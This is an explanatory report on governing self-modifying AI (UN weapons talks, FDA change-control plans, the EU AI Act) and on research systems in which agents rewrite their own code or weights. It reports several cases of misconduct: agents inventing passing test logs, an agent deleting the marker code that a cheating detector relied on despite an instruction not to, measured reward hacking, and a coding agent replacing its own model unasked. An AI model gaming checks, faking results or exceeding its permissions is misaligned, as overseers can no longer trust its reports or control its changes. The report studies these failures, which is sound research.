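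The UN talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, where a group of government experts has negotiated a draft called the rolling text. In 2025 the draft described a lethal autonomous weapon, roughly, as one that can identify or select a target and attack it without human intervention. This definition covers both fixed and learning weapons. The group's mandate ran until the convention's review conference in November 2026. The Congressional Research Service notes that the convention works by consensus, so a single country can block an agreement. Detailed international rules on retraining are therefore unlikely in the near future.

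### Medical devices with changes approved in advance

In the US, the maker of a medical device normally needs a new clearance from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. If the maker retrains a model often, this could mean applying several times a year. In 2022 Congress gave the FDA explicit power to approve a predetermined change control plan, which lets a maker make specified future changes without applying again.

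The FDA's guidance, which it finalized in December 2024, divides a plan for AI software into three parts:

- **The changes.** The maker lists what it intends to change and whether every device gets the same update. It also states whether people or the software itself will put the updates into effect.
- **The method.** The maker describes how it will collect data, retrain the model, test the result and release it, including the scores that a new version must reach.
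- **The effects.** The maker weighs the benefits and risks of each change and of the changes in combination.

The FDA approves the update procedure U, the acceptance test V, and the rules for choosing the data D. It doesn't review each new set of weights before it is used on patients. If a version fails the test, the maker can't release it under the plan. Changing the device's purpose also requires a new application.

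Caption Guidance, which the FDA authorized in February 2020, was an early device with a plan for future changes. The software helps people without specialist training take ultrasound images of the heart. It guides them in moving the probe and estimates image quality. A plan for such software could allow retraining on scans from more hospitals, provided that each new version rated image quality at least as well as the authorized one on scans not used to train it. The plan couldn't allow the software to start diagnosing heart disease, because that would be a new purpose.

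Congress also anticipated that many small changes could add up. The makers of many new devices get clearance by showing that their device is equivalent to an older one. They must compare it with the older device as the FDA cleared it, not with a version that its maker later changed under a plan.

### The EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act applies a similar idea to many products. Its strictest requirements for permitted uses cover "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or forms part of certain medical devices. Before selling one, the provider must complete a conformity assessment, a check that the system meets the Act's requirements. The system needs a new assessment after a substantial modification, meaning a change that the provider did not foresee in the first assessment and that affects compliance or alters the system's purpose.

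The Act has specific rules for systems that continue to learn after release. Changes do not count as substantial modifications if the provider determined them in advance and documented them for the first assessment. The provider must also reduce the risk that biased outputs will influence later inputs. A hiring program could have this problem because it would have no data on how the applicants it rejected would have performed.

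Approval in advance can be less demanding in the EU than in the US. The FDA itself examines a device maker's plan, but under the EU's AI Act, providers carry out their own conformity assessments for many high-risk uses, including hiring. The provider then decides in advance which changes are acceptable, although the authorities can investigate later. The Act exempts systems used only for military purposes, such as weapons.

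The Act became law in August 2024, and its requirements for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, have applied since August 2, 2025. The requirements for high-risk systems were due to apply in August 2026. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states provisionally agreed to postpone them to December 2, 2027 for uses such as hiring, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices.

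Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model takes on a provider's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the computing that went into training the original. Most fine-tuning uses far less. But the amount of computing is a poor measure of risk, since a short round of fine-tuning can remove a model's tendency to refuse dangerous requests.

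### One model under each approach

Suppose a model looks for collapsed lungs in X-rays. With completely fresh training data it would find 90 of every 100 cases, and it finds one fewer for each month that the data age, as hospitals change their scanners and patients. A full review takes five months. Under a plan approved in advance, the maker retrains every month and spends a month on testing. (All of these numbers are made up.)

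| Approach | Age of the data while the model is in use | Average cases found per 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Freeze the model for two years | 5 to 29 months | 73 |
| Review a new version every six months | 5 to 11 months | 82 |
| Retrain monthly under an approved plan | 1 to 2 months | 88.5 |

The approved plan does best here because the model is never far out of date. If the model lost only one case per 100 each year, the gap between the first and last rows would shrink from 15.5 cases to about 1.3, and freezing the model would be reasonable.

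More updates also create more chances for a mistake. If each new version has a 2% chance of a serious fault that the checks miss, the chance of at least one such fault in two years is about 8% with four reviewed versions and 38% with 24 monthly ones. A faulty monthly version would probably stay in use for a shorter time, and a maker could roll it back. Still, regulators who approve a plan should demand a better test than they would for a single version, because every later update will have to pass the same test.

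A missed fault in a weapon could lead to an attack on civilians, and an enemy may be trying to cause such a fault. Reviewing each version therefore makes more sense for target recognition than for X-rays, even though the review delays the model, making it older when it enters service. Approval in advance could still work for narrow changes, such as recognizing the same tank under new camouflage.

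Only advance approval could cover a system that chooses and makes its own changes, because freezing the model prohibits such changes and case-by-case review requires a person to approve each one.

An approved plan could let the X-ray software decide when to retrain and which cases to learn from, as long as people had fixed the purpose, the permitted data and the test. Writing a plan for an agent that rewrites its own code would be much harder, because nobody can list the changes in advance. The FDA and the EU both expect a description of the changes, although a regulator could in theory accept any change that passes a fixed test. Such a test would offer no protection if the agent could edit it.

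## How do AI agents rewrite their own code?

An agent that rewrites its own code needs a rule for deciding which rewrites to keep, since most changes to a complicated program don't help and many break it. The strictest rule requires a mathematical proof that a change is an improvement. Researchers have found this impractical, so most systems since 2025 try the change and measure the result. In the systems described here, the language model's weights stay the same and only the harness around it changes.

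### The Gödel machine

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a theoretical program that may rewrite any part of itself once it has proved that the rewrite is useful. One part of the program acts in the world, for example by steering a robot, while another part searches for proofs. The designer supplies axioms, formal statements that the program takes as true. They describe what each hardware instruction does, how the environment can respond, what earns a reward and what the starting program is.

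The program's goal is to maximize its utility, typically its expected total reward over the rest of its life. The proof searcher looks for a rewrite and a proof that running it now gives higher utility than leaving the program as it is. When it finds both, it runs the rewrite, which may replace even the proof searcher.

Some of these proofs could be short. Suppose a rewrite takes a minute to install and makes part of the proof searcher twice as fast. If the machine has years left to run, the rewrite will clearly save more than a minute, so the proof doesn't have to calculate the total reward with or without the rewrite.

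The rule also accounts for better rewrites that the machine might find later, because "leaving the program as it is" includes continuing to search. A proof in favor of switching now must therefore show that switching is better than searching further. For this reason, Schmidhuber calls each accepted rewrite globally optimal, given the axioms and the utility function. The machine could change its goal, but only if the change was better by the standard of the old goal.

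The first limit comes from logic. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that any consistent formal system that includes arithmetic contains true statements it can't prove. The machine therefore has to ignore some useful rewrites because it can't prove they help, and others because the proofs take too long to find. Engineers adopt unproved improvements all the time, which weakens Schmidhuber's argument that these limits shouldn't worry us because humans can't do much without a proof either. Ant International, for example, tested whether its new fraud model reduced chargebacks by running it for 66 days and counting them.

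*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu et al., 2025) explains why it is impractical for today's agents to prove that a change to their own code will help. If a programming agent gives itself a new tool for running tests, whether the tool helps depends on how the agent's language model was trained and what tasks it receives. A tool that suits one setup may confuse the agent in another. To prove that the tool helps, the agent would need axioms about how billions of weights respond to every project a user might bring. Nobody knows how to write such axioms, and if they were slightly wrong, the agent could validly prove that a harmful change would help.

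### Replacing the proof with a test

Zhang and colleagues at the University of British Columbia, Sakana AI and elsewhere developed the Darwin Gödel Machine, which replaces the proof with a programming test. It starts with one simple agent and builds an archive of that agent's descendants. Each round has five steps.

1. A selection program picks a parent from the archive.
2. A separate language model reads the record of a task that the parent failed and suggests one general improvement.
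3. The parent writes the improvement into a copy of its own code, which creates a new agent.
4. The new agent tries 10 programming tasks. If it can still edit code, it gets 50 more, and the most promising agents get another 140.
5. The archive keeps the new agent if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent.

The selection program favors agents with high scores and few working descendants. An agent's chance of selection is proportional to

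1/(1 + e^(−10(score − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + number of working children)

For example, an agent that solves 50% of its tasks and has four working children gets a selection weight of 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10. One that solves 40% and has no children gets 0.27, so the weaker agent is almost three times as likely to be picked. This gives a disappointing change a chance to become useful after later changes. The score fell twice in the lineage that led to the best agent.

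Zhang and colleagues ran 80 rounds with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the agents' model. The success rate rose from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, a set of real problems to fix in Python projects. It rose from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, where a different model attempted the tasks. The SWE-bench run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000.

The improvements were ordinary software engineering. The first agent could change a file only by replacing all of it. Its descendants could replace a single passage, make several attempts at a task and pick the best, and use earlier attempts to guide new ones. The final agent did about as well on SWE-bench as the best openly available agent designed by people, but worse than the best proprietary ones.

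Zhang and colleagues also ran versions of the system with parts removed. The table shows the best agent's success rate, in percent, on the tasks used during the search.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 50.0 | 38.0 |
| The first agent writes every edit | 39.0 | 28.0 |
| The highest-scoring agent is always the parent | 39.7 | 30.0 |
| Only the newest working agent survives | 23.0 | 14.0 |

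The second row is the most relevant to recursive self-improvement. It shows a version of the system in which the first agent wrote every edit, even as the agents it edited improved. This version still gained 19 points on SWE-bench, compared with 30 for the full system. Most of the gain came from repeated editing and testing, and letting improved agents write the edits seems to have added the other 11 points. Improved agents were also less likely to produce agents that couldn't edit code. In the full system, 51% of new agents could still edit code, compared with 33% in this version.

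The extra 11 points are less certain than the overall gain. The full system cost more than twice as much to run as the version in the second row, so the comparison between them was uneven. The paper reports repeated runs only for the full system on Polyglot, where three runs averaged 40.7%. Even the full system was only partly self-modifying, because the agents couldn't change the archive, the selection rule or the tests.

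A harness developed with one model often helped others too. The one developed with Claude 3.5 Sonnet raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score on SWE-bench from 19% to 59.5%, and o3-mini's from 23% to 33%. But the harness developed on Polyglot with OpenAI's o3-mini raised the two Claude models' scores by only about one point each. The value of a rewrite depends heavily on the model, which is one reason it's hard to prove that value in advance.

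### Cheating the test

Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine* reports that an agent sometimes wrote out the results of tests it had never run. In one case, it produced a fake log showing that all the tests had passed. The log then became part of the language model's input, and the agent went on as if its code had passed. The fault came from the model, which tended to invent tool results when its input was very long.

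Zhang and colleagues tried to use self-modification to stop agents from imitating tool calls. The harness inserted special markers whenever the agent really used a tool. A scoring program then checked the model's own text for these markers, since their presence there would mean the model was imitating a call. After 150 rounds, one agent had legitimately scored 1.67 out of 2, partly by removing invented results from its output.

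Another agent got a perfect score of 2 after only two changes in its lineage, but it hadn't solved the problem. It had removed the code that inserted the markers, despite an instruction not to change the markers, so the scoring program had none to detect.

The researchers had hidden the scoring program from the agents because cheating was more common when agents could see it. This wasn't enough, because the program relied on evidence from code that the agent could edit. It would be safer to record tool use outside the agent's code, where its rewrites can't affect the record. People discovered the cheating by reading the changes saved in the archive.

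### AIDE²: an agent that improves research agents

The Darwin Gödel Machine uses programming tasks as a stand-in for the ability to improve an agent. Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, chose tasks closer to AI research. Their system, AIDE², from the company Weco AI, has two nested loops.

In the inner loop, a research agent receives a program and a way to measure how well it works. The agent changes the program, runs each new version and sees its public score. It continues until it has spent a fixed amount of money, which covers both the language model and the computing used to run the programs, and then submits one version.

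The tasks come from three areas: training machine learning models, designing algorithms for hard puzzles like those in programming contests, and improving the harnesses of other agents. A grading program scores each submission on data hidden from the research agent. The agent's grade is its average score across all the tasks.

In a made-up example, two agents each have $5 to improve an image classifier. The first submits a version that gets 91% of the public images and 88% of the private ones right. The second submits a version that gets 92% and 85%. The first agent gets the higher grade despite its lower public score, because its improvement holds up better on new images.

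The outer loop applies the same method to the research agent's own code. A second agent reads the earlier versions and their grades, then rewrites the best one. The rewrite replaces that version only if it gets a higher grade. Every version has the same budget for each task, so it can't get a higher grade just by spending more. The Darwin Gödel Machine had no such limit, and its better agents cost more to run than the first one.

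In the main run, the outer loop made 99 proposals in eight days and accepted seven. The grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778. A research agent that Weco's engineers had developed over two years got 0.749 on the same tasks. The accepted rewrites came at steps 2, 6, 28, 39, 47, 63 and 85, so improvements were still appearing near the end. Two further runs accepted two and four rewrites, which suggests that the method works repeatedly but the number of improvements varies a lot.

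### What the seven rewrites changed

The first research agent always worked on its highest-scoring solution. This is fast at first, but it can leave an agent polishing a mediocre idea. The final agent chooses among five strategies, including a cautious one and one that rewrites the solution aggressively. On most steps it uses a standard rule that adds a bonus to each strategy's average score so far:

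average score + √(2 ln N / n)

N is the total number of steps, and n is the number that used the strategy being scored. After 20 steps, a strategy tried 12 times with an average of 0.70 scores 0.70 + 0.71 = 1.41. A strategy tried twice with an average of 0.55 scores 0.55 + 1.73 = 2.28, so the agent tries it again. Every five steps, the agent also takes its best solution and continues it under a different strategy.

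Another change shortened the agent's requests to the language model. The first agent sent its full history at almost every step, so each request was longer than the last. The final agent sends a short summary, plus up to three recent error messages if at least 15% of its attempts have crashed. Its requests were 7 times shorter on one set of tasks and about 50 times shorter on two others, so it could often afford more attempts with the same money.

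One change added a rule meant to stop the agent from picking a solution that had scored well by luck, but the rule never altered a choice when the researchers replayed old runs with it. Srikanth and colleagues say that the final agent is hard to interpret and that they don't know which parts drive its performance.

One rewrite also affected the grading. In one task, a single failed test case crashed the scoring program for all the others, and the final agent added a patch to prevent this. Srikanth and colleagues point out that the agent repaired the fault instead of exploiting it. Even so, some of the higher grade on that task may come from better scoring rather than better research, and an agent that can repair the private test might also be able to damage it.

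### Results outside the loop

The final grade of 0.778 is the best of many noisy measurements, so it probably includes some luck. Srikanth and colleagues therefore tested the agents on four outside benchmarks that were not used to select them, covering programming contests, machine learning competitions, research software and weather forecasting. The final agent matched or beat Weco's human-built agent on all four, which is much stronger evidence of improvement than the grade.

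The weather task, which was unlike any of the original tasks, required agents to improve the core of a physics-based forecasting program. Each version of the agent made three attempts. The final agent found the same kind of improvement every time, while the first agent and the human-built one each found a comparable solution at most once. However, the version from step 47 did better than the final one on both weather forecasting and machine learning competitions, even though the final one had a higher average grade.

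Reward hacking also fell, although the loop never measured it. Srikanth and colleagues asked the agents to speed up small programs for graphics processors, then put the results into real training programs to see how much of the speedup remained. The first agent's work counted as reward hacking in 55% of 38 cases, compared with 39% for the step-47 agent, 32% for the final agent and 39% for the human-built agent.

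These percentages correspond to about 21, 15 and 12 cases. The drop from 21 to 12 is probably more than chance, but the final agent's lead of three cases over the human-built agent could easily be luck. One rewrite includes a reminder that a private test will score the model's work and that the model should prefer solutions that generalize. That may explain some of the drop, but the researchers didn't test which rewrites caused it.

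### Who did the rewriting?

The human-built agent wrote every proposal in the main run of AIDE². It ran on Claude Opus 4.7, while the agents it was rewriting ran on Gemini 3 Flash, a cheaper model. Neither model's weights changed. One agent was therefore improving another, perhaps by putting the stronger model's knowledge of agent design into code. Srikanth and colleagues call this recursive self-improvement because each accepted rewrite becomes the starting point for the next.

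*Self-Improving Embodied Agents* (Dong, Xia and colleagues, 2026), a survey of robots and other agents, sets a stricter standard, under which recursion is shown only when a changed improvement process produces better improvements than the old one would have. Srikanth and colleagues ran such a test, which they call the ignition test. In one set of runs, the agent from step 47 took over the job of rewriting agents, while in another the human-built agent kept it. Both sets started from the same research agent, and each had three runs of 50 steps.

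The discovered agent's runs ended with an average grade of 0.780, and the human-built agent's with 0.782. The discovered agent got close to its final grade after about 20 steps, compared with about 40 for the human-built one, which might mean that it improves agents faster. With only three runs each and large differences between runs, Srikanth and colleagues consider the result inconclusive, and they couldn't afford enough runs to settle it.

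The discovered agent is therefore better at research tasks than the one it started from, and it can rewrite code without an obvious loss of quality. Whether it rewrites code better than the human-built agent is unknown. The Darwin Gödel Machine offers more direct evidence, since its agents did better when they rewrote themselves than when the first agent wrote every edit, but that comparison had unequal costs and too few runs.

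### Giving the agent better evidence

Researchers later changed different parts of the Darwin Gödel Machine's loop. *Huxley-Gödel Machine* changes how the system chooses which agent to modify next. It judges an agent by the scores of its descendants, so an agent with an average score can be chosen again if its descendants do well.

*Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026) builds on this system but changes the evidence behind each rewrite. In the earlier systems, the editing agent works from the record of one attempt at one task, usually a failure. The Mendel system sometimes gives it two attempts by the same agent at different tasks, and sometimes attempts at the same task by agents from two different lineages. These records already exist, so the comparisons require no extra tests.

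Comparing failures on different tasks could help identify the faulty part of an agent. Suppose an agent fails a task that requires it to find files, edit them, run tests and read error messages, and one of these four parts is faulty. An editor that guesses at random has a one in four chance of picking the right part. Now suppose the agent also fails a task that requires it to run tests, install packages and search the web. If both failures have the same cause, the faulty part must be running tests, because it is the only part both tasks require.

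If the failures have different causes, the same comparison leads the editor to a part that works. Liu and colleagues prove that, in a simplified model like this one, comparisons make a successful repair more likely if they are sound. In their simulations, comparisons don't help when they contain no extra information.

In the real experiments, the Huxley and Mendel systems both used Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a fairly small open model, and each had 200 task attempts and 24 rewrites. On about 60 SWE-bench tasks, the starting agent solved 68.3%, the Huxley system's agent 73.3% and the Mendel system's agent 78.3%. The gaps were much larger on Polyglot, where the three agents solved 50.8%, 77.9% and 93.2%.

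The agents developed on Polyglot then attempted SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of programming tasks, without further changes. The Mendel system's agent solved 26.7%, compared with 16.7% for the starting agent and 13.3% for the Huxley system's agent, so its improvements also helped outside Polyglot. The harness developed on SWE-bench also worked with a different model, raising DeepSeek-V4-Pro's score on that benchmark from 45% to 75%.

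It is less clear how much each kind of comparison contributed. The Polyglot score fell from 93.2% to 79.7% without comparisons across tasks, and to 74.6% without comparisons between lines. The latter is slightly below the score of the Huxley system, which uses neither kind. A useful addition shouldn't lower the score, so part of the difference is probably chance. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the cost of the experiments limited how often they could repeat them.

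### Removing the score

*Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (Ren, Rong and colleagues, 2026) describes ELITE, a system that removes scoring from the loop. ELITE asks a language model to read the agent's code and suggest seven improvements. It builds each one separately from the same parent, then checks that the seven variants run and haven't lost any essential functions, without testing them on benchmark tasks. The model compares the code of the variants that pass and combines compatible ideas in one new agent. If that agent passes a stricter set of basic checks, it replaces the parent.

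In one case, one variant let the agent read a program's complete output, and another told it whether the program had ended with an error. ELITE combined both features in a new agent. A system that could keep only one variant would have lost a useful feature.

Ren and colleagues compared ELITE with the earlier Darwin and Huxley systems, which used scores on SWE-bench Pro to guide their search. All three systems started from the same agent and used the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The results are averages over three runs, but the times and costs of the earlier systems come from their original runs.

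| Measure | Starting agent | Darwin | Huxley | ELITE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro (%) | 60.0 | 86.7 | 88.3 | 85.6 |
| SWE-bench Verified (%) | 64.0 | 63.3 | 65.3 | 73.3 |
| Polyglot (%) | 64.0 | 62.7 | 64.7 | 69.3 |
| Time to improve the agent (hours) | – | 43.2 | 15.7 | 4.9 |
| Cost | – | $45 | $30 | $8 |

The Darwin and Huxley systems improved greatly on the tasks they had practiced on but barely changed on the other two benchmarks. ELITE did almost as well on the practice tasks without having practiced on them, and did better on the other benchmarks. This suggests that the Darwin and Huxley systems had partly adapted to the test they practiced on. With a Qwen model, ELITE fell further behind on SWE-bench Pro, scoring 45.6% against the Darwin system's 50.0%, but still did better on the other benchmarks.

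ELITE probably works because the language model already contains a lot of knowledge about how to build programming agents. Even without a record of an agent's failures, it can propose showing the agent error messages. This reliance on existing knowledge may become a weakness once the model has no good changes left to propose, because the loop gets no feedback on which changes worked. In one run, performance fell after two of the five accepted updates, and the system had no way to detect it. Ren and colleagues found the drops only when they tested the agents afterwards.

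ELITE can work without a score partly because it still uses basic checks to reject agents that don't run properly. Without those checks, the average score over the three benchmarks fell to 52.0%, below the starting agent's 62.7%.

The three designs that select or rewrite agents most differently are easiest to compare with AIDE² by their evidence and their acceptance rule.

| System | Evidence for each rewrite | What decides which version continues |
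|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine | One failed task | Benchmark scores and the number of working children |
| AIDE² | Earlier agents and their grades | A higher grade than any earlier version |
| Mendel Gödel Machine | One failed task, or a comparison of two attempts | The scores of an agent and its descendants |
| ELITE | The agent's code and the history of its changes | Basic checks that the new agent works |

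An engineer who wants the best agent for one well-defined job may still prefer to choose by score. When Ren and colleagues tested all seven variants and kept the best one instead of combining them, the result on SWE-bench Pro rose to 91.7%, though in a single run. The results on the other two benchmarks were lower than ELITE's.

### Agents that save notes and skills

These experiments produce a new program that people can examine before they use it. Many deployed systems change more modestly, by saving text that they read in later sessions. The text may be a fact about the user (as in ChatGPT's saved memories), a standing instruction, or a skill, which is a reusable procedure for a type of task.

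Suppose a programming agent spends ten minutes discovering that a project's tests fail unless a database is running. It saves the instruction "start the database before running the tests" in its notes. The next session begins with this instruction in the model's input, so the agent avoids the delay. The agent now works better on this project, but it hasn't changed the code that reads and writes its notes.

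Niu and colleagues distinguish lasting changes from extra computation, and some research agents are close to the boundary. Live-SWE-agent, for example, changes its own tools while it works on a problem. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes it as the first software agent to evolve continuously as it runs. An agent that keeps such a tool for later sessions has changed itself, but if it discards the tool when the task ends, it has only done extra computation for that task.

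An agent that saves instructions without approval can count as modifying itself autonomously, while saving a fact is a weaker case. Neither is recursive unless what the agent saves also makes it better at writing later notes.

The main practical difference from the research systems is the acceptance test. AIDE² ran each rewrite on a set of tasks before accepting it, but an agent can save a note after a single experience. Suppose the payment tests fail one day because a server is down, and the agent writes "skip the payment tests, they always fail". Every later session may follow this advice, even after the server is working again, and the agent may miss real faults in the payment code until someone reads the notes and deletes the line. The damage stays within the project.

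## Can a model change its own weights?

An agent that rewrites its code or saves notes does not change its model's weights. Since 2025, researchers have shown language models changing weights, including their own. Some models write training examples, and an ordinary training program uses them to compute the weight changes. One model wrote new values into its weights directly, with no training. In a test by a security company, a coding agent used standard training tools to replace the model it ran on, although nobody had asked it to.

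### A model that writes its own training data

*Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) describes SEAL, a system from MIT. Its main task is to store the facts from a short passage in a model's weights, so that the model can later answer questions about the passage without seeing it.

Fine-tuning on the passage alone barely works. Suppose the passage says that a bridge opened in 1932 and cut a 40-minute ferry trip to five minutes. Training on this sentence makes the model better at completing it, but may still leave the model unable to answer "How did people cross before 1932?" SEAL's model therefore first writes a list of implications, which Zweiger and colleagues call a self-edit. The list might include "Before 1932, people crossed by ferry" and "The bridge saved 35 minutes".

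The model learns to write useful lists by trial and error.

1. The model writes five different lists for one passage.
2. For each list, a program fine-tunes a separate copy of the model on the passage and the list. To save computing, it trains only a small set of added weights.
3. Each copy answers questions about the passage without seeing it.
4. The program keeps the list whose copy scored best. After 50 passages, it fine-tunes the original model to write lists like the winners.

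The procedure has an inner loop, which updates a copy of the model to find out what it can learn from a list, and an outer loop, which improves the model's list-writing. The next round starts from the model produced in step 4, so only the improvement in list-writing carries over, not the facts the copies learned.

The table shows how often the model Qwen2.5-7B answered correctly after training on different material, using one passage at a time.

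| Training material | Correct answers (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 32.7 |
| The passage | 33.5 |
| The passage and the model's own list, before the outer loop | 39.7 |
| The passage and a list by GPT-4.1 | 46.3 |
| The passage and the model's own list, after two rounds of the outer loop | 47.0 |

Learning to write better lists added 7.3 points. The model's lists became about as useful as those of GPT-4.1, a much larger model, since its 0.7-point lead is too small to mean much. Asking for longer lists also raised the score, but the outer loop improved on the longer lists by a similar margin, so length doesn't explain the whole gain. Each further round added less than the one before.

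In a second experiment, a model with 1 billion weights had to solve visual puzzles after seeing a few examples. Here the self-edit was a choice of settings, such as whether to add rotated copies of the examples and how large the training steps should be. There were only eight test puzzles, with five attempts at each. The model solved none of them without an update. Using its own settings, it succeeded in 8 of the 40 attempts (20%) before the outer loop and 29 (72.5%) after it. With a fixed group of settings that researchers had worked out earlier, the model solved every puzzle, but the team had picked puzzles that it could solve with those settings.

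### What SEAL leaves to people

*Self-edit* makes the process sound more independent than it is. According to *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026), a follow-up study, a self-edit could in principle be any program that changes the system. In both studies, though, the model writes only training data and settings, and a fixed procedure turns them into new weights. In the notation of the toy spam filter, the model controls D and a few settings of U. People supply the rest of U, and they also supply the questions that make up V. (A company called doubleAI goes further in doubleAI's *Can LLMs redesign themselves as they train?* (2026), where an agent inside a training run can also change the training objective, the update rule and the network's design.)

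SEAL needs questions with known answers, which is a serious limit because most new text doesn't come with them. Zweiger and colleagues suggest that the model could write its own questions while the passage is still in its context. This would let SEAL learn from almost any document, but the model could then earn a high reward by writing easy questions that repeat the wording of its list.

Each test is also slow, taking 30 to 45 seconds, because the program has to fine-tune and question a whole model. A round with 50 passages and five lists per passage needs 250 tests, which take two to three hours if run one after another.

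SEAL is also prone to catastrophic forgetting. When Zweiger and colleagues applied a series of self-edits to one model, its results on earlier passages gradually got worse, though they didn't collapse. The reward didn't penalize forgetting, so training didn't favor self-edits that protected older facts. A long series of self-edits would need a better way to preserve earlier knowledge.

### Editing the numbers directly

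Fan and colleagues removed the training program. They gave Qwen3.5-27B, an open model with 27 billion weights, access to its own weights and asked it to get better at competition mathematics. Earlier in November 2026, Takehi and colleagues had described a much stronger model editing a small model's weights in this way.

A session starts with a report on how the model did on 256 practice problems. On each turn, the model can run Python code that reads or replaces weights, answer practice problems with or without its edit, or read its hidden states. Hidden states are the numbers each layer of the network passes to the next. The model may run its network up to 20 times and its code up to 200 times. The edit affects only these test runs, and the model doing the reasoning keeps its original weights.

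The Python session turns off gradients, which ordinary training depends on, and blocks code that runs a training program, loads a model or uses the internet. It also blocks some shortcuts, such as multiplying a whole matrix by one number, which would have much the same effect as changing how randomly the model picks its words. The model therefore has to work out which weights to change and by how much.

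It can't write billions of numbers one at a time, so each edit is a short rule. In an early session, the model saw that nearly all its finished answers were right but that most of its answers ran out of space. It took 20 answers that had finished and 20 that hadn't, averaged the hidden states of each group at layer 8, and subtracted one average from the other. The difference, scaled to length one, is a direction u that separates unfinished answers from finished ones. The model then weakened what the layer writes along this direction:

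new W = W − αuuᵀW

W is a matrix through which the layer writes its output, uᵀW picks out the part of that output along u, and α is the share of that part to remove. The model chose α = 0.05. If the layer used to write 10 units along u and 4 at right angles to u, it now writes 9.5 and 4.

To test whether an edit helps, the model answers the same problems with the old and new weights. Both runs use the same random seeds, which fix the chance element in choosing words. Pairing the answers removes most of the noise from some problems being harder than others. In its last test of the layer-8 edit, the model answered 39 problems three times with each set of weights. Fourteen answers were right only with the edit and four only without it, a gain of (14 − 4)/117, or 8.5 percentage points.

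The same edit helped much less on 490 new problems with a longer answer limit, raising accuracy from 57.2% to 58.3%. The model had tried many edits and tested this one on practice problems it had also used in its search, so some of the 8.5-point gain in its own tests was probably luck. The shorter answer limit in those tests may also explain some of the difference.

### Eight sessions and three edits

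Fan and colleagues then added the check on reserved practice problems and let the model compare up to four edits at once. They ran eight sessions, and in five the model submitted nothing. In sessions 3, 4 and 7 it found no edit worth keeping. The table shows the other five sessions, with changes in percentage points.

| Session | Edit | Reserved problems | 490 new problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Raised a timing setting in 7 layers | +2.5 | +0.5 |
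| 2 | Changed one direction in the last layer | +6.6 | +4.0 |
| 5 | Changed a memory setting in one layer | +0.2 | Withdrawn |
| 6 | Changed a memory setting in nine layers | +0.2 | Withdrawn |
| 8 | Raised a timing setting slightly in 48 layers | +2.5 | +6.6 |

The gains in sessions 2 and 8 are far too large to be due to chance. For session 8, the 95% confidence interval runs from 5.0 to 8.1 points. The gain in session 1 could easily be due to chance.

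The check stopped two edits that looked useless, but it predicted poorly how much an edit would help. Sessions 1 and 8 got the same score on the reserved problems, yet one session's edit then helped about thirteen times as much as the other's. The check also used the shorter answer limit. Nobody evaluated the withdrawn edits on the new problems, so some of them might have helped.

The two successful edits look quite different. Session 2 used the formula above with α = 5, which turns ten units along u into −40, so the edit reverses the signal and makes it four times as strong. Session 8 added 0.5 to a setting in every linear-attention layer, a type of layer that keeps a running summary of the text so far. The model's explanation was that the change makes old material fade faster, so that long reasoning gets stuck less often. This is plausible, but the higher score doesn't prove it.

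### Better reasoning, or more finished answers?

An answer counts as wrong if the model is still thinking when it reaches 16,384 tokens. Before any edit, 33.6% of answers hit this limit. The edit from session 8 cut this to 26.1%, and the one from session 2 cut it to 28.8%.

These figures show how often the model finished an answer and how often a finished answer was correct. The original model finished 66.4% of its answers and got 57.2% of all answers right, so 86% of the finished answers were correct. After session 8's edit, it finished 73.9% and got 63.8% right, so the share was still 86%. It was also 86% for session 2. If 86% of the extra answers the model finished after session 8 (7.5% of the total) were right, they would add about 6.5 points to its accuracy, almost exactly the gain Fan and colleagues measured.

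The edits therefore seem to have helped almost entirely by getting the model to finish more answers. This is useful, because users need finished answers and the edited model needs no extra computing, but it gives little reason to think that the model became better at mathematics itself. The gain might also shrink with a higher limit. Only 5.6% of the original model's answers were stuck repeating themselves, so most of the answers that hit the limit may just have needed to be longer.

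Each submitted edit replaced the last, and the accuracy of the model in use rose over the eight sessions from 57.2% to 57.8%, then 61.3%, then 63.8%. Fan and colleagues describe this as the model getting better and better, but every session started from the original weights and differed from the others only in its random seed, so the later sessions learned nothing from the earlier ones. Three separate results come out in rising order one time in six by chance. If session 1 had come last, its edit would have replaced the best one, and accuracy would have fallen from 63.8% to 57.8%.

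A stronger experiment would let the model edited in session 8 run session 9 on its own new weights. Fan and colleagues list this among their next steps. The model might find a second problem to fix, or the easy gain from finishing answers might already be gone.

### Smaller models, and a damaged copy

Three smaller models from the same family did much worse. The 2B model, with 2 billion weights, made no edit. Nine out of ten of its code runs failed, and it described itself as "a text model without actual neural network weights". The 4B model ran 17 paired tests, and the edited version solved nothing in any of them. It still kept adding changes and withdrew them only at the end.

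The 9B model submitted an edit that cut its accuracy from 47.5% to zero. It had tested its edits only on problems it already got wrong, so it couldn't detect when an edit made it fail problems it had previously solved. The same mistake would have been just as harmful in an ordinary retraining pipeline.

Fan and colleagues conclude that the ability to improve one's own weights emerges as models get larger. The evidence is suggestive but limited. Each smaller model had only one complete session on its own weights. Under the same settings, the 27B model also failed to improve itself, though it did withdraw its edit. It succeeded in other sessions, which had a shorter answer limit that reduced the compute needed for testing and, later, better tools. The smaller models might also have done better with the same changes.

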